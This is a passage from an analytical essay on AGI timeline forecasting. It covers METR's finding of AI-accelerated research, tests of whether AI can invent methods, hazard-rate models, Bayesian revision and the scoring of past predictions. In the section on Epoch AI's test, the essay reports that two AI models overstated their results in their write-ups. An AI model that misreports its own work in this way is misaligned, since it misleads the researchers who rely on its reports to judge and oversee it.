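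Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says one could argue from Anthropic's released models alone that the pace had barely changed apart from a single jump.

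The result is more credible because METR's team, by Mowshowitz's account, had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

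Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt. The company's internal index of abilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One Gemini 4 model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

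The companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things. Progress can also accelerate without help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores and compared how well each predicted later ones. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, a method people invented.

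### From twice the progress to ten times the work

A doubling implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), who is now at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole acceleration in effective compute, so they must arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

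Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two matter equally:

rate of new methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

Allowing for uncertainty about how much AI contributes, she takes the rate of new methods to be two to three times the old one. If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, reaching that rate requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace requires even more labour. Her final estimate is roughly ten times the labour, and she notes that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

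Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions how much of this is due to AI. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half.

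Both could be right, since the company may have bought the extra computing only because AI could use it. AI labour has sped up research in a company whose computing was also growing, so if growth in computing slows around 2030, more AI labour alone will bring a smaller speed-up.

### Can AI invent a method?

METR's doubling mostly reflects better results on tasks with clear answers, and ordinary improvements could have produced it. To find the missing ingredient, AI would have to be able to invent something. Epoch AI tested this ability fairly directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It chose a recent training method that two models had never seen, gave them the problem the method solves, and let each spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

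Two newer models did better but still fell short, even with prior knowledge of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

AI does much better when somebody else has set the question. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. AI's efficiency on this measure had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, so AI probably passed the best of these experts around the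 middle of 2026.

These results are compatible because choosing the next experiment is a different skill from thinking of a method nobody has tried, and so far AI seems far better at the first. But one invented method is a very small sample, and a weakness measured in October 2026 may not last long when a related skill doubles every three months.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, AI researcher Lambert (2026) expects the gap to persist. He agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, which will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature". He expects good ideas to become more valuable as they become easier to carry out.

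Even on Lambert's view, AI would raise the chance of finding the missing idea, because people could test their guesses faster. If engineering takes up a share f of the search and AI does it s times as fast, the whole search goes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

times as fast. With f at three-quarters and s at nine, that is exactly three. With f at one-half, the search can never go more than twice as fast, however good AI becomes at engineering.

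Whether AI can help find the missing idea also depends on which idea it is. An AI that forgets what it did last month can still run a week-long experiment on forgetting, so it might well help to solve continual learning. But if AI lacks the ability to originate ideas, as Benson-Tilsen believes, then finding that ingredient may require the missing ability. O'Neill compared AI progress to Moore's law, which looked smooth but depended on many separate breakthroughs. AI may need another breakthrough that it can't make itself, in which case progress could stall until people made it.

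### How far the loop could run

Kokotajlo's forecast requires AI to improve AI research, the better AI to improve it further, and this loop to continue until it supplies everything that is missing. Erdil doubts the loop would last that long. He told Patel it would have to deliver something like ten years of progress in six months, without more computing power and with little new data except what AI generates. He doesn't think existing evidence justifies much confidence in that, which is why his figure is only 10–20%.

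Ten years of progress in six months is twenty times the old pace. METR measured about twice the old pace, at a company whose computing power was still growing. Under Cotra's simple formula, finding new methods twenty times as fast with the same experiment compute would take 400 times the labour, and that figure doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

AI could conceivably supply that much labour, since a company can run many copies of its best model. But nobody has tested whether the formula still holds with so much labour per experiment. Researchers with nothing left to test would be like the engineers of 1799, who had Cayley's sketch of an aeroplane but no engine. Schulman similarly said that today, a model that writes far more code than a person still doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive. Cotra, who is more worried than Erdil, points out that if the acceleration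 compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in that time.

### Raising the hazard rate

In the worked example, h is 0.1 a year, and an idea takes one year to have its effect. If AI helps find the missing idea about as much as Cotra thinks it helps find ordinary improvements, h roughly triples, to 0.3. The table shows the effect of this increase if it happens at the end of 2027, about when Kokotajlo expects full automation, or at the end of 2028.

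| With a 50% chance that AGI needs | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One idea, with no extra help from AI | 38% | 78% |
| One idea, with h tripled from the end of 2028 | 42% | 89% |
| One idea, with h tripled from the end of 2027 | 45% | 89% |
| Three ideas in a row, with no extra help from AI | 30% | 51% |
| Three ideas in a row, with h tripled from the end of 2027 | 31% | 77% |

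Help from AI adds only a few percentage points to the 2030 forecast, because little time is left to search. It adds much more to the 2040 forecast, especially for someone who thinks several ideas are missing. However high h is, the forecasts cannot exceed 60% for 2030 and 90% for 2040, the chances that the trend alone reaches its threshold by those dates. These limits rise if AI also speeds up the trend, unless the trend forecast already includes that speedup, as the AI Futures Model does.

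Tripling h permanently is a strong assumption. If the chance of discovery depends on effort, h is roughly each year's effort divided by all the effort so far. If effort triples once and then grows at the old rate of about 10% a year, h triples at first but gradually falls as the total builds up faster. With that jump at the end of 2027, the forecasts for one missing idea are 44% by 2030 and 85% by 2040. To keep h at 0.3, research effort would have to keep growing by about a third every year. The human workforce can't supply that growth, and AI could supply it only while its own numbers or abilities kept growing.

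## Setting tests in advance and revising the forecast

A forecaster who has chosen values for q (the chance that AGI needs an undiscovered idea) and h (the yearly chance of finding it) should write down in advance which results would change them. Otherwise almost any result can seem to confirm what they already believed. Each test needs a task, a passing score, a deadline and limits on the help an AI may have. The forecaster should also estimate how likely an AI would be to pass if a key idea were still missing, and how likely if it weren't. If the two probabilities are equal, the result gives no reason to change the forecast, however hard the test is.

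A test can also be so demanding that it gives no warning before AGI arrives. In March 2025, Thane Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* that no known method would lead to AGI, and pointed readers to a list of results that would change his mind. One reader complained that any AI that achieved them would already be AGI. Another didn't see why one of the results, finishing a Pokémon game, would require AGI.

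### Learning an unseen game

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote ten predictions, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing five tasks by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing five harder ones. She scored them in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). One of the easier tasks was to play Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only general-purpose software around the model. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. Claude Fable finished another in about 50 hours in June, and Cotra counted the test as passed.

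The internet is full of advice about Pokémon, so an AI that passed the test might have relied partly on memory. For the harder version, Cotra chose Slay the Spire 2, a newer card game, and required the AI to match the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of practice. By August, AI agents had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up, even with software built for the game.

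The result also depends on what the scorer counts. Cotra thinks computation is the fairest basis for comparison. She estimates that a child's brain uses about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and a leading model about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the child uses as much computation in one second as the model uses on 2,500 tokens. By that measure, Claude learned the game more efficiently than a child would. A sceptic who cares about learning from little experience would instead count moves, and Claude made a large number of them (112,000).

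A good score on a new game would be strong evidence that AI can learn during a task, but it wouldn't show that the AI retains what it learned. To test that, someone could give the AI a related game a month later and see whether it starts out playing better than an AI that never played the original. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the software around the model, as it partly did on ARC-AGI-3.

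### Rediscovering a known result

Patel proposes training an AI only on texts from before 1700 and timing how long it takes to discover general relativity. The AI couldn't have read the answer, so a pass would be overwhelming evidence that it can originate ideas. But a failure would mean very little, because the AI would have far less text to learn from than a modern model. It would also have to repeat two centuries of physics and mathematics, partly without experiments, since Einstein relied on nineteenth-century work on electromagnetism and curved spaces.

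A later cut-off, such as 1910, would make the test fairer but would put more of the answer in the training data. The examiner can also give away part of the discovery by asking the right question. An AI that produces a theory of gravity on request has not shown that it would have noticed the need for one. Epoch AI's test with a held-back training method is cheaper to run but has the same weakness, because the researchers told the models which problem to solve.

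### Improving with more time

In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed the evidence that would change his forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, he was eager to know how quickly an AI's performance rises with the time it spends on a task, and how that rate compares with people's. He thought the answer could make his forecast dates much earlier or much later.

In a 2024 METR study, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts on a set of AI research tasks when both had two hours. The agents started fast but gained little from more time. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the agents.

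Suppose, as a simplification, that each doubling of working time adds a fixed number of points:

score = a + b × log₂(hours)

Suppose people gain 10 points per doubling of time and an AI gains 5, but the AI is 20 points ahead after an hour. People catch up after four doublings, or 16 hours. If next year's AI is 40 points ahead after an hour and still gains 5 per doubling, people need eight doublings, or 256 hours. The AI now stays ahead on tasks up to sixteen times as long, although it is no better at using extra time. The time horizon can therefore rise without any improvement in b, the gain per doubling, which is where a lack of continual learning would show.

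A low b could result from a missing idea or just from poor note-taking software. Developers can raise b by running many attempts side by side and keeping the best, so the test should specify how many copies may work at once.

### Counting breakthroughs

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, proposes watching directly for new ideas. It describes a slow path and a fast path to AI that can replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. According to the essay, if AI is to reach that point within three or four years, there should be at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably one that lets AI learn continually or work reliably for hours.

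Nearly two years later, this indicator is hard to judge. Scores in mathematics and coding have risen as the fast path requires, but no newer technique has clearly mattered as much as reasoning models. This could mean that AI is on the slow path, or that it needed fewer breakthroughs than the essay assumed. The indicator would be easier to judge if the essay had said who decides what counts as a breakthrough, or how much a new method must speed up a stated trend to count as one.

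### Revising q after a result

Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities for a test into a revision:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if missing) ÷ P(result if not missing)

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster puts q, the probability that the ingredient is missing, at 50%, so the odds are 1 to 1. The test is whether an AI built with today's methods will match a top player at a new game after 50 hours of practice. The forecaster gives the AI a 10% chance of passing if the ingredient is missing and a 60% chance if it isn't. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or one-sixth, and q falls to 14%. A failure multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, and q rises to 69%.

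The dates below use the trend forecast and discovery rate from the earlier worked example, and ignore the time that passes before the result.

| Result | q | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 50% | 38% | 78% |
| Pass | 14% | 54% | 86% |
| Pass that practice on similar games might explain | 33% | 45% | 82% |
| Failure | 69% | 29% | 73% |

The third row raises the chance of a pass without the ingredient from 10% to 30%, to allow for developers training on many similar games. That change alone removes about half the effect of a pass. Passing a second, similar game also shouldn't divide the odds by six again, because the same training might explain both passes.

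The forecaster can check these numbers before any result arrives. There is a 35% chance of a pass, which would put q at 14%, and a 65% chance of a fail, which would put it at 69%. The weighted average is about 50%, the starting value. A forecaster who expects q to fall whatever the result should lower it now.

The test has to specify today's methods because a pass with a new method might show that the ingredient really was missing and that somebody has just found it. In that case, the forecaster should leave q unchanged and treat the ingredient as found.

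### Most forecasts were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared many people's predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

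Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. AI solved such a problem in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of a Millennium-type result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

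Todd wrote the first version of the 80,000 Hours guide in March 2025, and some readers accused it of repeating company hype. Todd now counts about three of its figures for the end of 2026 as on track and three or four as too slow. In August 2025 Todd also made formal forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, including that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which looked about right in October.

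Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. When a score grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but the first looks negligible.

These results should raise confidence in the trend forecast more than they lower q, because most of the measures are tests with checkable answers, and scores on those can rise whether or not an idea is missing. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Cotra's ten predictions show a similar split. AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, with several systems getting perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.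 But she could find no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party by itself, and organising a wedding was far beyond what AI could do.

Measures of real work might reveal a missing ingredient sooner, but they currently conflict. Revenue has beaten most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own revenue forecast, though, may prove too high.

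*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projected METR horizons with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could do at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate. If horizons for real work grow as fast as METR's, the forecast is 20 months early. If they grow more slowly, as Naam finds for OpenAI between June and October, the gap will keep widening, as a sceptic would predict. Four months is too short to tell which is happening.

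### Scoring the bear case

*A Bear Case* is worth examining closely because Ruthenis committed to many predictions in it. The outcomes below are based on results in earlier sections, and the FrontierMath scores come from Todd.

| Ruthenis's prediction, March 2025 | By December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Larger models bring small gains, and even GPT-6 changes little | Wrong about GPT-6's abilities, though size was only one cause |
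| Reinforcement learning helps little where answers are hard to check | Open, with some support from METR's tests of judgement |
| Models fail outside the environments they trained in | Wrong for unfamiliar small games, open for ordinary work |
| Longer reasoning probably won't solve mathematics | Wrong for well-posed problems |
| AI probably beats FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but may take years | Slightly too early: 40% by then, 94% by September 2026 |
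| Agents lose their way in complex software | Wrong for many large tasks that are easy to check |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself prove misleading | Wrong in mathematics |
| AI raises productivity mainly as a tool | Right at Google DeepMind, less clearly so at Anthropic |
| Any mass layoffs in favour of AI turn out to be a mistake | Open |
| AGI needs a different approach, probably found in the 2030s | Open |

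Ruthenis did badly at predicting what AI would achieve in mathematics and coding. His central claim and his prediction about work that is hard to check are still unresolved. He gave no probabilities for most of these predictions, so nobody can score them properly. He also expected rival views to lose most of their support by the end of 2025. But 80,000 Hours reports that, after scepticism in 2025, many experts suddenly began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion.

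To his credit, Ruthenis wrote down in advance what might undermine his view. He said that if mathematics was solved, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might be invalid. AI hasn't solved all of mathematics, but it has done enough that his unresolved predictions deserve less confidence under his own rule. The rule would have been more useful with a number, because readers can't tell from it how far to revise their forecasts or in which direction.

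His dates were also earlier than his title suggests. He thought only a few insights remained and that they would take roughly 5 to 15 years, which puts AGI between 2030 and 2040. Lifland's median at the time was 2031. They disagreed much more about how AGI would arrive than about when.

### Five sets of dates from one group

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in enough detail for readers to distinguish new evidence from changes to the model. The table gives median dates for AGI, defined here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

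| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| December 2025 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | A new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Evidence |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods, some evidence |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the group | | Evidence |

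Newspapers often overstated the first change. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI automating its own development during 2027. The group considered that the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later.

The December revision came mostly from correcting the model. With Lifland's median settings, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five extra years to a lower estimate of how much early AI speeds up research. Slower projected growth in computing and staff added one year, and including the computing needed for experiments added another. Changes to other settings added the last year. Of that year, 0.6 years, or about an eighth of the total delay, came directly from observing AI, because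 time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues revised their forecasts mostly because of new evidence, which included results for three new models and an improved version of METR's test. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. About six months of that change came from his judgement that a shorter horizon would be enough.

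The methods based on coding speed and revenue followed in August. Kokotajlo was struck that these and the time-horizon method gave nearly the same date. But Lifland and colleagues admitted that they may have unconsciously chosen settings that fitted what they already believed, which would make the agreement less impressive. They also said that their dates now assumed AI development would go as fast as technically possible, a change that can bring a date forward without any new evidence.

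The group also compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%. The result depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on time horizons alone was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the original graph had shown the wrong curve. It would be better to choose the averaging method before the results come in.

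The largest revision toward earlier dates came in November. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, everyone in the group thought one likely in 2027. Lifland and colleagues revised their model much as Bayes' rule requires. From its thousands of simulated futures, they kept only those in which, by November 2026, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The median arrival in these futures was February 2027. Keeping only those that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the median later, because fitting both figures required a slower rise.

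This method works well when the observation was reasonably likely under the model. Here it was very unlikely, so the few futures consistent with it were unusual. Such a surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong. The group looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion, and gave more weight to simpler extrapolations that pointed to later in 2027.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that forecasters updated too much on AGI. Many people who expect AGI to arrive late accept that AI may automate AI research, but they expect a shortage of data from other kinds of work to hold it back afterwards. METR's finding is about equally likely whether or not they are right about the shortage, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly change their minds about it. It should still make them expect automated AI research sooner.

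### Errors that a written record exposes

The magazine The Argument reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that people who reasoned from their feelings about AI had done badly. Subtler mistakes are easier to catch if the forecaster has written down the earlier numbers.

One way to avoid revising the forecast is to rename the missing idea after AI passes the test for it. Suppose a sceptic gives a 30% chance that AGI needs a missing idea for continual learning, a 20% chance that it needs some idea nobody has named, and a 50% chance that nothing is missing. AI then passes a test of continual learning that it had a 10% chance of passing in the first case and 60% in the other two. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the missing idea is for continual learning falls to 7%, and the probability that it is an unnamed one rises to 27%. Some increase in the unnamed share is legitimate, but the total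 probability that an idea is missing has fallen from 50% to 33%. A sceptic who still says 50% has renamed the missing idea without revising the forecast.

Trend forecasters make their view untestable when they call every new method "scaling". Patel raised this problem in December 2025 when he asked, "What are we scaling?" If reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning counts as more of the same, then no discovery could show that the old methods lacked something. The sign of this mistake is that a forecaster never counts any past idea as having been missing. Sceptics can also stretch their terms. *A Bear Case* says the new approach could be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture", so almost any route to AGI could count as confirmation. Both sides can avoid the problem by listing in advance which methods count as current ones.

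Another error is to add a delay for breakthroughs that the trend already includes, such as reasoning models. Repeated misses in the same direction are a sign of this error. A forecaster can also check for it by testing whether the same delay would have improved forecasts from two or three years ago.

Doubts about a model can justify earlier dates as well as later ones, though people often treat them as a reason only for later ones. In December 2025, Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes, but evidence from the following year suggested that the model had been too slow. Kokotajlo instead widened his range in both directions, raising the probability he gave to drastic change by the end of 2026 to 9%.

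A longer tail on the late side is justified. If AGI is four years away at the expected speed of progress, it would take eight years at half that speed and two years at double. The slow case adds four years and the fast case removes only two, so if both are equally likely, the average date gets later but the median doesn't change. The AI Futures Project adds that evidence for later dates can make a forecaster less certain, because computing and staff grow more slowly further ahead, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.
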